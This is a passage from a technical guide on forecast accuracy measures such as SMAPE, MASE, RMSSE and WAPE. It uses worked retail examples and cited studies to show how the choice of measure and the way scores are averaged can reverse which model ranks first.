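A report that gives only the name "SMAPE" leaves the reader to guess between scores that differ by a factor of two. Citing a paper doesn't fix this, because people disagree about who proposed what. PerMetrics credits Armstrong with the version that has absolute values in the denominator and Makridakis with the one on the 100% scale. According to Hyndman, Armstrong left out the absolute values and Makridakis kept the factor of 2. The names of newer variants can also be ambiguous. In 2025, Slawek Smyl proposed a "Sparse-Proof MAPE" in Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners. Its abbreviation, msMAPE, was already in use for a different modification by Chen and Yang.

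So the report should print the formula and the scale. It should also give the rule for 0/0, the number of months the rule affected, and any clipping or rounding of the forecasts before scoring. The name and version of the software help as well, since defaults change. For the 60-month series with twelve monthly cuts, all of this fits in a short note:

*SMAPE is the mean of 2|y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|) over 72 forecasts per model (12 cuts, 6 months each), on the 0–200% scale. Negative forecasts became 0 before scoring; there was no rounding. No month had zero sales.*

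Publishing the forecasts themselves is even safer. The file would have 72 rows, each with the cut, the month, the actual value and both models' predictions, and readers could use it to check the score or calculate a different error measure. Hyndman could establish that the M3 scores didn't match any known formula only because the organisers had kept the forecasts.

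## What SMAPE rewards, and when another error measure reverses the ranking

Scoring the same SARIMA and Prophet forecasts with a different error measure sometimes changes which model ranks first. Each error measure *rewards* a particular kind of forecast, meaning that this kind gets the lowest average score. Two measures that reward different kinds of forecast can rank the same two models differently, even when both scores are correct.

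### Forecasts that are too high and too low

If two forecasts miss by the same number of units, SMAPE gives the worse score to the one that is too low. When actual sales are 100, the scores are:

| Forecast | Absolute error | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 110 | 10 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 150 | 50 | 50% | 40.0% |
| 200 | 100 | 100% | 66.7% |

SMAPE's denominator includes the forecast, so the error of a high forecast is divided by a larger number. This effect is small for errors of 10% but large for errors of 50%.

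The first and last rows show a symmetry that does hold. Half the actual value and twice the actual value get the same score, because SMAPE depends only on the ratio r = forecast / actual:

2·|ŷ − y| / (ŷ + y) = 2·|r − 1| / (r + 1) = 2·|tanh(½ ln r)|

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is almost equal to its input near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Forecasts of double and half the actual value get the same score, because ln 2 and ln ½ differ only in sign. For small errors the score is almost equal to |ln r|, the absolute error on the log scale. A forecast 10% too high has a log error of 9.53% and a score of 9.52%. A forecast ten times too high has a log error of 230% but a score of only 164%. SMAPE is therefore roughly the mean absolute error of log sales, with the largest errors scaled down.

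Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, relate this to an old complaint about MAPE. A forecast of zero never has a MAPE above 100%, but the MAPE of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. With SMAPE, a forecast of zero scores 200%, and the score also approaches 200% as forecasts get ever higher.

Published descriptions sometimes get the asymmetry wrong. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) states that SMAPE treats positive and negative errors equally. In a post on Hyndsight, Hyndman admits that his 2006 paper with Koehler gave the direction of MAPE's asymmetry backwards, referring to the asymmetry that appears when the actual value and the forecast swap places. He blames the word "positive". Error is usually the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low, but it's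 easy to read it the other way. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, instead subtracts the actual value from the prediction, so a positive error there means the forecast was too high. It is safer to write "too high" or "too low".

Forecasters disagree about how much SMAPE's asymmetry matters. Paul Goodwin and Richard Lawton showed in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999) that the measure is far from symmetric when errors are large, and that a larger error can sometimes get a better score. This happens, for example, with negative forecasts in Makridakis's formula. Hyndman accepts these facts but doesn't find the debate useful, because he thinks the importance of symmetry depends entirely on the problem.

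Hyndman's point holds for a retailer. Ordering too much leaves unsold stock, ordering too little loses sales, and which costs more depends on the product. A measure that penalizes both errors equally per unit would not match those costs either. But SMAPE's asymmetry can still decide a close comparison. A model that is always 20% too high scores 18.2%, and one that is always 20% too low scores 22.2%, although their absolute errors are equal.

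When a tester picks the model or setting with the lowest score, any bias in the error measure affects the choice, even if nobody deliberately skews a forecast. Some people also worry that an asymmetric measure tempts planners to skew their forecasts. Patrick Bower, a supply-chain manager, calls this a myth in an opinion piece in Foresight (2025). About 20 years earlier, his consulting team had analysed several businesses and found that all of them forecast too much demand, whatever accuracy measure they used. Bower attributes this to the optimism of sales and marketing staff, and he may well be right.

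### The forecast with the lowest expected SMAPE

SMAPE hardly rewards forecasts that are too high, although the table above might suggest that it does. The table fixes the actual value and varies the forecast, whereas a forecaster commits to one forecast without knowing the actual value. For a forecast of 100, sales of 90 give a score of 10.5% and sales of 110 give 9.5%. The larger penalty when sales are low is a reason to forecast lower, and it nearly cancels the effect in the table.

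A short derivation shows how nearly. Let f be the forecast and y the outcome, both above zero, so the score is 2·|y − f| / (y + f). Now raise f by a tiny amount. If the outcome is above f, the score falls at a rate of 4y/(y + f)². If the outcome is below f, the score rises at the same rate, 4y/(y + f)². The expected score is lowest where the two balance, which means that

Σ p(y)·y/(y + f)² over outcomes below f = Σ p(y)·y/(y + f)² over outcomes above f

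where p(y) is the probability of outcome y. Without the factor y/(y + f)², this equation would say that f has half the probability on each side, so f would be the median. The factor makes it a weighted median, in which some outcomes count for more than others. (The weights contain f itself, so in general we have to solve the equation numerically.)

MAE and MAPE also reward a kind of median. With MAE every outcome has the same weight, and with MAPE the weight is 1/y. For a forecast of 100, the weights compare as follows, each scaled to be 1 for an outcome of 100:

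| Outcome | Weight in MAE | Weight in MAPE | Weight in SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

With MAPE, low outcomes pull the forecast down strongly. SMAPE gives less weight to outcomes far from the forecast, but the reduction is the same above and below the forecast if we measure distance by ratio.

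The effect on the best forecast depends on how sales vary. Suppose first that every value between 50 and 150 is equally likely, and then that sales follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal) with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale:

| Sales | Best for MAPE | Best for MAE | Best for SMAPE | Best for squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 50 to 150 | 86.6 | 100 | about 100.5 | 100 |
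| Lognormal, median 100 | 77.9 | 100 | 100 | 113.3 |

In both cases SMAPE rewards practically the same forecast as MAE. With lognormal sales the best forecast is exactly the same for both, because the distribution and SMAPE's weights are both symmetric on the log scale. MAPE rewards forecasts well below the middle of the distribution, and squared error rewards forecasting the mean.

A retailer who needs the mean, for instance to add up forecasts for many products, can therefore lose accuracy by choosing models with SMAPE. In the lognormal case, a model that forecasts the true median every month has an expected SMAPE of about 38.4%, and one that forecasts the true mean has about 39.5%, even though both use the same information about future sales. A gap of about one percentage point could appear between SARIMA and Prophet merely because the tester converted one model's log forecasts to means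 and the other's to medians.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows how badly a mismatch can mislead by scoring three forecasters on 100,000 simulated daily values of a very volatile asset. The statistician knows the process that generates the data and forecasts the true mean for each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. In the table, percentage error is the error divided by the actual value, and relative error is the error divided by the forecast. Both are fractions, so 1 means 100%.

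| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician ranks first only on squared error. The pessimist, who has no skill, ranks first narrowly on absolute error and by a factor of 18 on percentage error. The optimist ranks first on relative error.

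Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, who knows the same process as the statistician but also knows which measure will be used to score the forecasts. This forecaster gives the mean for squared error, 0.455 times the mean for absolute error, a number barely above zero for percentage error and 2.366 times the mean for relative error. The fourth forecaster ranks first on every measure, tied with the statistician on squared error. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or say which summary of the possible outcomes they want, such as the mean or the median, and then use a measure that rewards it.

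### Products with many months without sales

SMAPE and the retailer's needs diverge most for products that sell only now and then. Suppose demand is 0 in 60% of months and 2 units in the other 40%, so the mean is 0.8. With months of zero sales and a zero forecast counted as 0%, three constant forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast for every month | SMAPE | MAE | RMSE | Total forecast for 10 months |
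|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.80 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 0.8 (the mean) | 154% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 8 |
| 2 | 120% | 1.20 | 1.55 | 20 |

The mean forecast ranks last by SMAPE, though it is the only one of the three that would lead the retailer to order the right amount over ten months. It scores 200% in the 60% of months without sales and 86% in the others, for an average of 154%. The zero forecast scores 0% in the months without sales and 200% in the others, for an average of 80%.

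Every forecast above zero gets the same 200% in a month without sales, so those months have no influence on how large a positive forecast should be. The best SMAPE forecast is therefore either zero or the amount the product typically sells in a month with sales, and never something in between. Which of the two wins depends on the share of empty months. If the best positive forecast has a SMAPE of 40% in the months with sales, then forecasting zero wins as soon as more than 44% of the months are empty. (All this assumes that the software counts a correct zero as 0%. If it drops those months, the zero forecast scores 200% and falls from first place to last.)

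According to Kolassa's 2026 paper, SMAPE rewards a forecast of zero when demand is sufficiently intermittent, though Kolassa calls such a forecast typically useless. For products sold in whole units, SMAPE always rewards a whole-number forecast, even when average demand is 2.5 a month. Kolassa concludes that SMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it.

Changing to MAE or MASE doesn't solve the problem, as the MAE column shows. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, simulated a product that sells in 30% of periods, with an average sale of five units, and forecast 12 steps ahead for 800 such series. They measured accuracy with MASE and with RMSSE, which is a scaled version of RMSE. The ranges cover four lengths of history, from 24 to 200 periods:

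| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine deciles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Mean of the history | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 |

TimesFM-3 is a large pretrained network from Google that outputs nine deciles, the values that split its forecast distribution into ten equally likely parts. By MASE, its median forecast comfortably beats automatic ARIMA, but always forecasting zero does even better. By RMSSE, the order reverses. The two TimesFM-3 rows use the same network output and differ only in whether the tester takes the median or the mean. Ebrahim and colleagues also simulated stock levels using the median forecasts and found persistent shortages.

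*Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025) proposes a version of SMAPE meant to cope better with both sparse and large-valued series, as long as neither the data nor the forecasts are negative. *Know Your Errors!* (Kolassa, 2025), a reply in the same issue of *Foresight*, calls for simulations to find out how any error measure behaves in different situations.

Chen and Yang's earlier modification adds a term to the denominator so that small sales figures no longer inflate the score. With a simple version of this, adding 1 to the denominator in the example above, forecasting zero scores 53%, forecasting the mean 79% and forecasting two units 80%. The scores are closer together, but the zero forecast still ranks first. Adding a constant can't change that, because the larger the constant, the more the measure resembles MAE, which also favors a zero forecast when most months have no sales.

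### The case for keeping SMAPE

SMAPE still has an advantage for a product that sells every month, because its upper limit keeps one bad month from dominating the average. Suppose a model has an error of about 10% in five months, and in the sixth a supply problem cuts sales to 1 unit when the forecast was 50. MAPE for that month is 4,900%, and the six-month average is about 825%. SMAPE for the month is 192%, and the average is about 40%. Chen and colleagues count this resistance to outliers as a strength of SMAPE. However, above a certain point SMAPE barely distinguishes bad forecasts from disastrous ones.

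SMAPE also has no units, so a tester can compare forecast errors for a product that sells ten a month and one that sells ten thousand. Many older results use it, including those of the M3 and M4 competitions. This matters little for M3, because anyone can rescore its forecasts with another measure, but a reader who wants to compare results with a study that reports only SMAPE has to use SMAPE too.

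*Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares the major measures by statistical criteria and by their usefulness to readers. It concludes that no measure is best on every criterion, but that symmetric MAPE and mean squared error are preferable for reporting the results of a single method.

When an established product sells every month and its monthly forecasts are off by 10% or 20%, SMAPE is close to the absolute error on the log scale. That is sensible to measure if a 10% error matters equally in a quiet month and a busy one. Kolassa's word "dangerous" fits products with many zeros. For other products, the stronger criticism is that a different measure may match the retailer's costs more closely.

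### Two ways to reverse a ranking

MAE and SMAPE can disagree about which of two forecasts is better for two separate reasons. The numbers here are invented:

| Actual sales | Forecasts | MAE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 22.2% |
| 100 | 122 | 22 | 19.8% |
| 10 and 1,000 | 10 and 900 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 10 and 1,000 | 15 and 1,000 | 2.5 | 20.0% |

In the first pair, the forecast of 80 is closer to the actual value of 100 in units but further away as a ratio. It has a lower MAE than any forecast above 120, but a higher SMAPE than any forecast from 100 to just below 125. The two measures therefore disagree only if the other forecast is between 120 and 125. This range widens as errors grow, and for a forecast of 50 it runs from 150 to 200.

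In the second pair, the ranking reverses even though the models are not close. One model misses by 100 units in the big month, and the other misses by 5 units in the small month. SMAPE gives the first error as 10.5% and the second as 40%, so it ranks the first model higher, although that model is twenty times worse by MAE. A retailer who sells mostly at Christmas will see this kind of reversal more often than the first, because a percentage measure gives a quiet February the same weight as December.

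In the six-month holdout from the last section, with sales of 100, 90, 120, 130, 150 and 220 units, the December forecast was 40 units too low. That error accounts for 28% of the SMAPE, 40% of the total absolute error and 62% of the total squared error. If one model is more accurate in December and the other from July to November, the choice of measure may well decide which ranks first.

If model A's forecast lies between the actual value and model B's forecast in every month, A ranks ahead of B on MAE, RMSE, MAPE and SMAPE, so switching between these measures can't reverse the ranking. A tester can check the saved forecasts for this month by month, then examine the months where it fails.

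### MASE, RMSSE and WAPE

Three other measures avoid dividing by each individual month's sales. All of them allow comparisons between products of different sizes.

In full, the formula for *MASE*, the mean absolute scaled error, is:

MASE = [ (1/H) · Σ |y(t) − ŷ(t)| ] / [ (1/(T − m)) · Σ |y(t) − y(t−m)| ]

The upper sum covers the H months of the holdout, and the lower sum covers training months m + 1 to T. With m = 12, the denominator is the average error of a seasonal naive forecast, and with m = 1 it is the average month-to-month change. In the six-month holdout, the MAE is 100/6 = 16.7 units. If the seasonal naive forecast missed by 20 units on average during training, MASE is 0.83.

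Hyndman and Koehler introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and recommended against every measure that the M and M3 competitions had used. They proposed scaled errors as the standard because the denominator is zero only if every value in the history is the same. A MASE below 1 means that the model's errors in the holdout were smaller on average than the naive errors in the training data. The model may still have done worse than the naive forecast in the holdout if that period was easier to forecast than the training data.

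MASE, like MAE, rewards forecasting the median. Kolassa warns in slides (SAP, 2016) that tuning a method on MASE or a weighted MAPE biases the forecasts whenever future demand is skewed, because both are rescaled versions of MAE.

The denominator is also MASE's weak point. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a benchmark of pretrained forecasting networks, one near-constant series on Danish hydropower raised the average MASE of two neural models to around a million across a group of 47 electricity series. Ordering the models by average rank gave the same result with or without that series.

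Short histories cause a milder problem. With 24 months of data and m = 12, the denominator is the average of only 12 differences. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated seasonal series from a single process and found that the denominator varied by about a third from one series to the next at this length, compared with 9% for series with 200 observations. This noise changes the size of the MASE but not which model wins on that series, because both models share the denominator. If a product's sales have grown tenfold, the denominator comes mostly from years when sales and their changes were small, so every recent error looks very large after scaling.

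*RMSSE*, the root mean squared scaled error, has the same structure but squares the errors:

RMSSE = √( [ (1/H) · Σ (y(t) − ŷ(t))² ] / [ (1/(T − m)) · Σ (y(t) − y(t−m))² ] )

In the example, the squared errors average 433, so the RMSE is 20.8 units. If the seasonal naive forecast had an RMSE of 26 in training, the RMSSE is 20.8 / 26 = 0.80. RMSSE favors forecasts of the mean, so it suits decisions about total volumes, and it still works when many months have no sales. However, a single large miss can determine which model ranks first. If a one-off bulk order doubles sales in one month, that month counts heavily against every model, and most heavily against the one with the lowest forecast, which was probably lowest by chance.

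*WAPE*, the weighted absolute percentage error, divides the total absolute error by total sales:

WAPE = Σ |y(t) − ŷ(t)| / Σ |y(t)|

For the six months, the total absolute error divided by total sales is 100/810 = 12.3%. A manager can easily understand this as "we were wrong about 12% of our volume". The measure is sometimes called weighted MAPE, because it equals a MAPE in which each month counts in proportion to its sales. It also rewards forecasting the median, and months with high sales dominate it. It is undefined if nothing was sold in the holdout, and can become very large if almost nothing was. *Phorecaster365* reports such cases with the data they affect instead of replacing them with an arbitrary constant.

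| Measure | Forecast it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | A median that leans towards low values | Months with sales at or near zero |
| SMAPE | Close to the median, or zero if many months are empty | Months without sales |
| MASE | The median | Histories that are nearly constant or have grown a lot |
| RMSSE | The mean | Single extreme months, and the same histories as MASE |
| WAPE | The median | Holdouts with almost no sales |

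For one product at one training cut, MAE, MASE and WAPE always rank the models in the same order, because they have the same numerator and their denominators are the same for every model. Replacing MASE with WAPE in that case therefore doesn't provide an independent check on the ranking. Testers who want one can add a measure with a different target, usually RMSSE.

Squared errors don't show the direction of a miss either, so it helps to report the *bias*, the average of forecast minus actual. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) does this for a car manufacturer, using RMSSE to compare models, WAPE to express the error as a share of volume, and a bias measure to catch models that consistently forecast too little.

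Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that has an upper limit, like SMAPE, but not SMAPE's asymmetry. They divide each absolute error by the sum of that error and the error of a benchmark forecast for the same month. If sales are 100 and the seasonal naive forecast is 120, then forecasts of 90 and 110 both give 10/(10 + 20) = 0.33. They average these values to get M, and report M/(1 − M). In this example the result is 0.5, which they interpret as an error about half that of the benchmark. Like SMAPE, the measure hardly distinguishes between very large errors. Before the final conversion, an error five times the benchmark's gives 0.83 and an error fifty times the benchmark's gives 0.98.

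### How the M4 competition combined SMAPE and MASE

The organisers of the M4 competition used both SMAPE and MASE, and ranked the entries by the *overall weighted average* (OWA). It compares each method with Naive 2, the last value adjusted for season:

OWA = ½ · ( SMAPE / SMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE / MASE of Naive 2 )

The organisers averaged SMAPE and MASE over all the series, then divided each average by that of Naive 2. This puts the two measures on a common scale, since SMAPE is a number like 8% and MASE a number like 0.9. An OWA of 0.9 means that a method's errors were about 10% smaller than those of Naive 2.

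Ebrahim and colleagues recalculated all three scores on 1,000 of M4's monthly series, using the official test period of 18 months. Here are eight of their methods, in order of SMAPE:

| Method | SMAPE (%) | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in M4) | 7.82 | 0.889 | 0.831 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues (third in M4) | 7.95 | 0.912 | 0.849 |
| Smyl's hybrid network (first in M4) | 7.98 | 0.907 | 0.848 |
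| TimesFM-3 | 8.05 | 0.929 | 0.862 |
| Chronos-2 | 8.11 | 0.917 | 0.860 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 8.45 | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 8.50 | 0.939 | 0.891 |
| Naive 2 | 9.22 | 1.092 | 1.000 |

Sorting by MASE instead of SMAPE swaps three pairs of neighbours in the ranking: the third-placed entry and Smyl's network, TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2, and exponential smoothing and ARIMA. Exponential smoothing's SMAPE is 0.05 percentage points lower than ARIMA's, but ARIMA's MASE is 2.8% lower, so ARIMA has the better OWA. The best and worst methods are the same under both measures.

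When SMAPE and MASE rank models differently, OWA decides between them by giving equal weight to the same relative improvement in either measure. The equal weights are a convention. Both measures favor forecasts close to the median, so a model that consistently forecasts too little for a product with skewed demand can also score well on OWA.

### How often the measures disagree

Recent studies of how the error measure affects model rankings range from near agreement between measures to complete reversal. In a large experiment, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found only small discrepancies between the rankings that different measures produced, especially when the measures were of the same type. Cerqueira et al. (2025), in *ModelRadar*, report that most measures agree on the best model if the sample is large enough.

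*QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, ranked its models once by mean absolute error and once by mean squared error. CrossFormer, a neural network, came first both times and the same three models came last, but the models in between moved by up to three places. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.73. For individual forecasting tasks, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.72, so about one pair of models in seven changed order.

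Chen (2026), in *Forecasting Method Selection for Digital Marketing Budget Pacing*, is closer to the retailer's case. It ran a rolling-origin backtest on three public data sets, two of retail demand and one of sales from search advertisements, and its models included SARIMA and Prophet. MAPE and RMSE systematically ranked the models differently on series with strong promotional spikes. Methods that combine many decision trees had the lowest RMSE on the retail-style series, while two neural networks had the lowest MAPE on the intermittent advertising data. The advertising result needs caution because MAPE is undefined when sales are zero, so the ranking depends on how the tester handles those periods.

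*The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper about Nixtla's forecasting libraries, reports the starkest reversal, in a test of several models on retail demand. NHITS, a neural network, had the best MASE averaged over individual products but the worst score on an RMSSE weighted toward products with more sales. Automatic exponential smoothing had the worst MASE but the best weighted RMSSE, 0.673 against 1.888 for NHITS. Replacing negative forecasts with zero changed neither ranking.

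The likely explanation is that NHITS trains on absolute error by default and so learns to forecast medians, which are zero for many retail products. According to the paper, only retraining the network with a different objective would prove this. Whatever the cause, a retailer who chose by MASE alone would have picked a model whose forecasts totaled only 70% of actual demand.

Averages over thousands of series with few zeros give similar rankings whichever measure the tester uses, especially in the top and bottom places. Rankings differ more when demand is skewed, spiky or often zero, and when the leading models are close. A backtest of SARIMA and Prophet on one product has only two models, which may well be close, and 72 overlapping forecasts for each, so the tester can't assume the agreement found in the large studies. The tester should choose the measure before scoring anything, according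 to whether the retailer needs the median or the mean, and should also compare each model's total forecast with total actual sales. In the example from *The Nixtlaverse*, that comparison would have shown the 30% shortfall that MASE didn't reveal.

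## Averaging errors over cuts and series

A backtest with fifty products and twelve cuts produces 600 SMAPE scores per model, which the retailer has to combine before choosing a model. How the retailer combines them can decide which model ranks first, even if every score is correct.

These invented scores, in percent, are for SARIMA and Prophet on five products at three cuts:

| Product | SARIMA, cuts 1, 2, 3 | SARIMA, mean | Prophet, cuts 1, 2, 3 | Prophet, mean |
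|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 10, 11, 12 | 11 |
| B | 10, 12, 11 | 11 | 12, 14, 13 | 13 |
| C | 14, 13, 15 | 14 | 16, 15, 17 | 16 |
| D | 18, 20, 19 | 19 | 20, 22, 21 | 21 |
| E | 50, 60, 100 | 70 | 50, 45, 40 | 45 |
| Mean of the five | 20.0, 22.8, 31.0 | 24.6 | 21.6, 21.4, 20.6 | 21.2 |

Prophet has the lower overall mean SMAPE, 21.2% against 24.6% for SARIMA. But SARIMA is more accurate on four of the five products, by two percentage points at every cut. Prophet ranks first only because of product E. Without that product, SARIMA's mean is 13.25% and Prophet's is 15.25%.

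### What each layer of averaging can hide

Each score in the table is already an average over the six months of a holdout. Suppose SARIMA's 8% for product A at the first cut is the average of monthly errors of 4, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 12%, while Prophet's error is 10% in every month. SARIMA has the lower average, but if the supplier needs three months to deliver, the order depends only on months four to six, where SARIMA averages 10.7% and Prophet 10%.

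Averaging over cuts can hide a change over time. On product E, both models start with an error of 50%, then SARIMA gets worse while Prophet improves. If the market for E has changed for good, the third cut is the best guide to next year, with a gap of 60 points. If a stock shortage distorted the third cut, the first two are a better guide, with an average gap of 7.5 points. The average gap over all three cuts is 25 points in either case. In the bottom row of the table, a static split would have ranked SARIMA first only at the first cut, where it wins 20.0% to 21.6%.

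The average over products hides how much each product contributes. Product E accounts for 57% of SARIMA's total score. This is typical, because a product that is hard to forecast has a high SMAPE under any model, and models can differ more on it. A plain mean over many products therefore mostly measures performance on the difficult ones.

### Which summary suits which decision

Several reasonable summaries of the same table disagree:

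| Summary over the five products | SARIMA | Prophet | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.6% | 21.2% | Prophet |
| Median | 14% | 16% | SARIMA |
| Products won | 4 | 1 | SARIMA |
| Geometric mean of errors relative to Prophet's | 0.97 | 1 | SARIMA |
| Worst product | 70% | 45% | Prophet |

The *mean* is right when the retailer must use one model for everything and a point of SMAPE costs about the same on every product. Under these conditions Prophet is the better choice, because SARIMA beats it by eight points in total on products A to D but loses to it by 25 on E. Costs are rarely quite equal, though, since a point of SMAPE costs more on a product that sells ten thousand units than on one that sells ten.

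The median describes the accuracy for a typical product well. It is a poor basis for choosing a model when rare failures are expensive, because SARIMA could score 200% on product E at every cut and its median would still be 14%.

Real data can produce the same conflict. *Measuring Forecasting Accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) examined 4,779 monthly forecasts for 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care products, whose staff had changed the forecasts their software produced. For the 3,394 forecasts that staff had raised, the changes increased the mean absolute percentage error from 31.0% to 40.6%, even after the most extreme 2% of errors were dropped, but reduced the median absolute percentage error from 25.5% to 20.7%. The worst of the raised forecasts tended to fall in months with low sales, where percentage errors become very large. Such errors increase the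 mean but have little effect on the median.

The *win rate*, the share of products on which one model beats the other, is the right measure when the retailer wants to know which model will probably do better on the next similar product. It does not measure the size of a win or a loss. Ties are common for products that rarely sell, so a report should give wins, ties and losses. If two models tie in 60% of months, a model that wins 25% and loses 15% is the better one, although "wins 25% of months" sounds poor. Over the 15 pairs of scores in the table, SARIMA has 12 wins, one tie and two losses.

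### The geometric mean of relative errors

Davydenko and Fildes recommend a summary that takes account of the size of the differences but is less sensitive to extreme products. For each series, the tester divides the model's MAE by that of a benchmark, then averages the logarithms of these ratios and converts the result back:

AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ nᵢ·ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ ), with rᵢ = MAE of the model on series i / MAE of the benchmark on series i

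Here nᵢ is the number of forecasts scored on series i. A result of 0.90 means that the model's error is typically 10% smaller than the benchmark's.

The logarithms are needed because an ordinary average of ratios is misleading. If a model halves the benchmark's error on one product and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse than the benchmark. Swapping the two makes the benchmark look 25% worse than the model. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in both cases.

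Davydenko and Fildes allow other error measures in place of MAE, so the formula also works on the SMAPE scores of the five products. With Prophet as the benchmark, SARIMA's ratios are 0.82, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 1.56, and their ordinary average is 1.00, a tie. With SARIMA as the benchmark, Prophet's average ratio is 1.06, so Prophet looks 6% worse. The geometric means are 0.97 and 1.03, so SARIMA's error is typically 3% smaller whichever model is the benchmark.

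This measure suits a retailer who thinks in proportional improvements and whose products differ widely in difficulty. Cutting an error from 11% to 9% then counts for more than cutting it from 21% to 19%. By this measure, the staff in the study of changed forecasts reduced the MAE by about 10% on average, by 4% where they raised a forecast and by 29% where they lowered one.

The same argument applies to MASE, because averaging it over series gives an arithmetic mean of ratios. An average MASE above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the naive forecast was better on a typical series.

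The geometric mean has limits too. The ratio of two MAEs is biased if it comes from only a few forecasts, though Davydenko and Fildes found the bias negligible with more than four per series. If a model makes no errors on a series, the logarithm is undefined. Davydenko and Fildes suggest substituting a small number such as 0.001, then trimming enough of the extreme ratios to exclude the affected series. If more than about 30% of the series are affected, they recommend using the win rate instead. A tester who drops extremes should name the products dropped, because they may be the ones the retailer needs to know about, like E.

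### Weighting by sales volume

A plain mean gives every product the same weight. If forecast errors cost money in proportion to sales, the average should weight each product by its volume or revenue.

In the five-product table, SARIMA is two points better on each of A to D and 25 points worse on E, so the ranking depends only on E's share of the weight. Prophet ranks first if that share is above 2/27, or 7.4%, and the plain mean gives E 20%. With errors weighted by sales, SARIMA leads by about 1.5 points if E brings in 2% of sales, but Prophet is well ahead if E is the bestseller.

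WAPE computed over all products together already weights each product by its sales volume in the holdout. A product that sold unexpectedly well therefore gets extra weight, which favours models that forecast high. Fixing the weights from sales before the first cut avoids this problem. Volume weighting is wrong where small products matter for other reasons, such as rarely used antidotes in a hospital pharmacy.

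### How the 200% limit hides a disaster

Suppose a retailer has 100 products that each sell ten units a month. Model X has a SMAPE of 10% on 99 of them and forecasts 10,000 units for the last product. Model Y has a SMAPE of 13% on all 100.

| Summary | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean SMAPE | 11.9% | 13% |
| Median SMAPE | 10% | 13% |
| Products won | 99 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of MAE relative to Y's | 0.84 | 1 |
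| Mean absolute error in units | about 101 | about 1.3 |

The 10,000-unit forecast has a SMAPE of 199.6%, which adds less than two percentage points to the mean over 100 products. A forecast of 100 units would have added nearly as much. Model X ranks first on every summary except the last, although following its forecasts would leave the retailer with almost a thousand months' stock of one product.

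SMAPE has an upper limit, which keeps one odd month from deciding a comparison. The limit applies whether the odd month comes from a quirk of the data or a fault in the model. Listing each model's ten largest errors in the data's original units takes a minute and distinguishes the two cases.

### When series have different numbers of scores

Every product in the five-product table has three cuts, so averaging first over cuts or first over products gives the same result. In practice, new products have fewer cuts. Suppose SARIMA averages 10% and Prophet 12% over an established product's twelve cuts, while SARIMA averages 40% and Prophet 30% over a new product's two. SARIMA ranks first if the tester pools all 14 scores (14.3% against 14.6%), but Prophet ranks first if the tester averages within each product and then across products (21% against 25%).

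Pooling gives each forecast the same weight, while averaging by product gives each product the same weight. A retailer whose range changes slowly may prefer pooling. One that often launches products should probably average by product, or score new products separately.

A model may also have no score for some products, because its software failed or it needs more history than they have. Its average then covers an easier or harder set than its rival's. Both averages should cover only the combinations of product and cut that both models could forecast, and the report should give the number left out. Islam and Mohammed, for instance, state that their marketplace had 5,779 customers, that only about 2,200 of them had the 13 months of history its system requires, and that 1,887 of those met the requirement at at least one cut.

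### Scoring each product or the total

Volume weighting still scores each product separately. A retailer planning warehouse space or cash needs a forecast of the total, where errors on individual products can cancel. Suppose two products each sell 100 units. One model forecasts 120 and 80, so it misses each product by 20 units but gets the total right. Another forecasts 105 for both, so it misses each product by 5 units and the total by 10.

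Islam and Mohammed measured how far this can move a ranking. They focused on the method that the marketplace had in production, which takes the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum:

| | Market total | Single customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series scored | 1 | 1,887 |
| Cuts | 22 | 8 |
| Error measure | WAPE | RMSSE |
| Rank of the production method | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
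| Methods significantly better than it | 0 | 19 |

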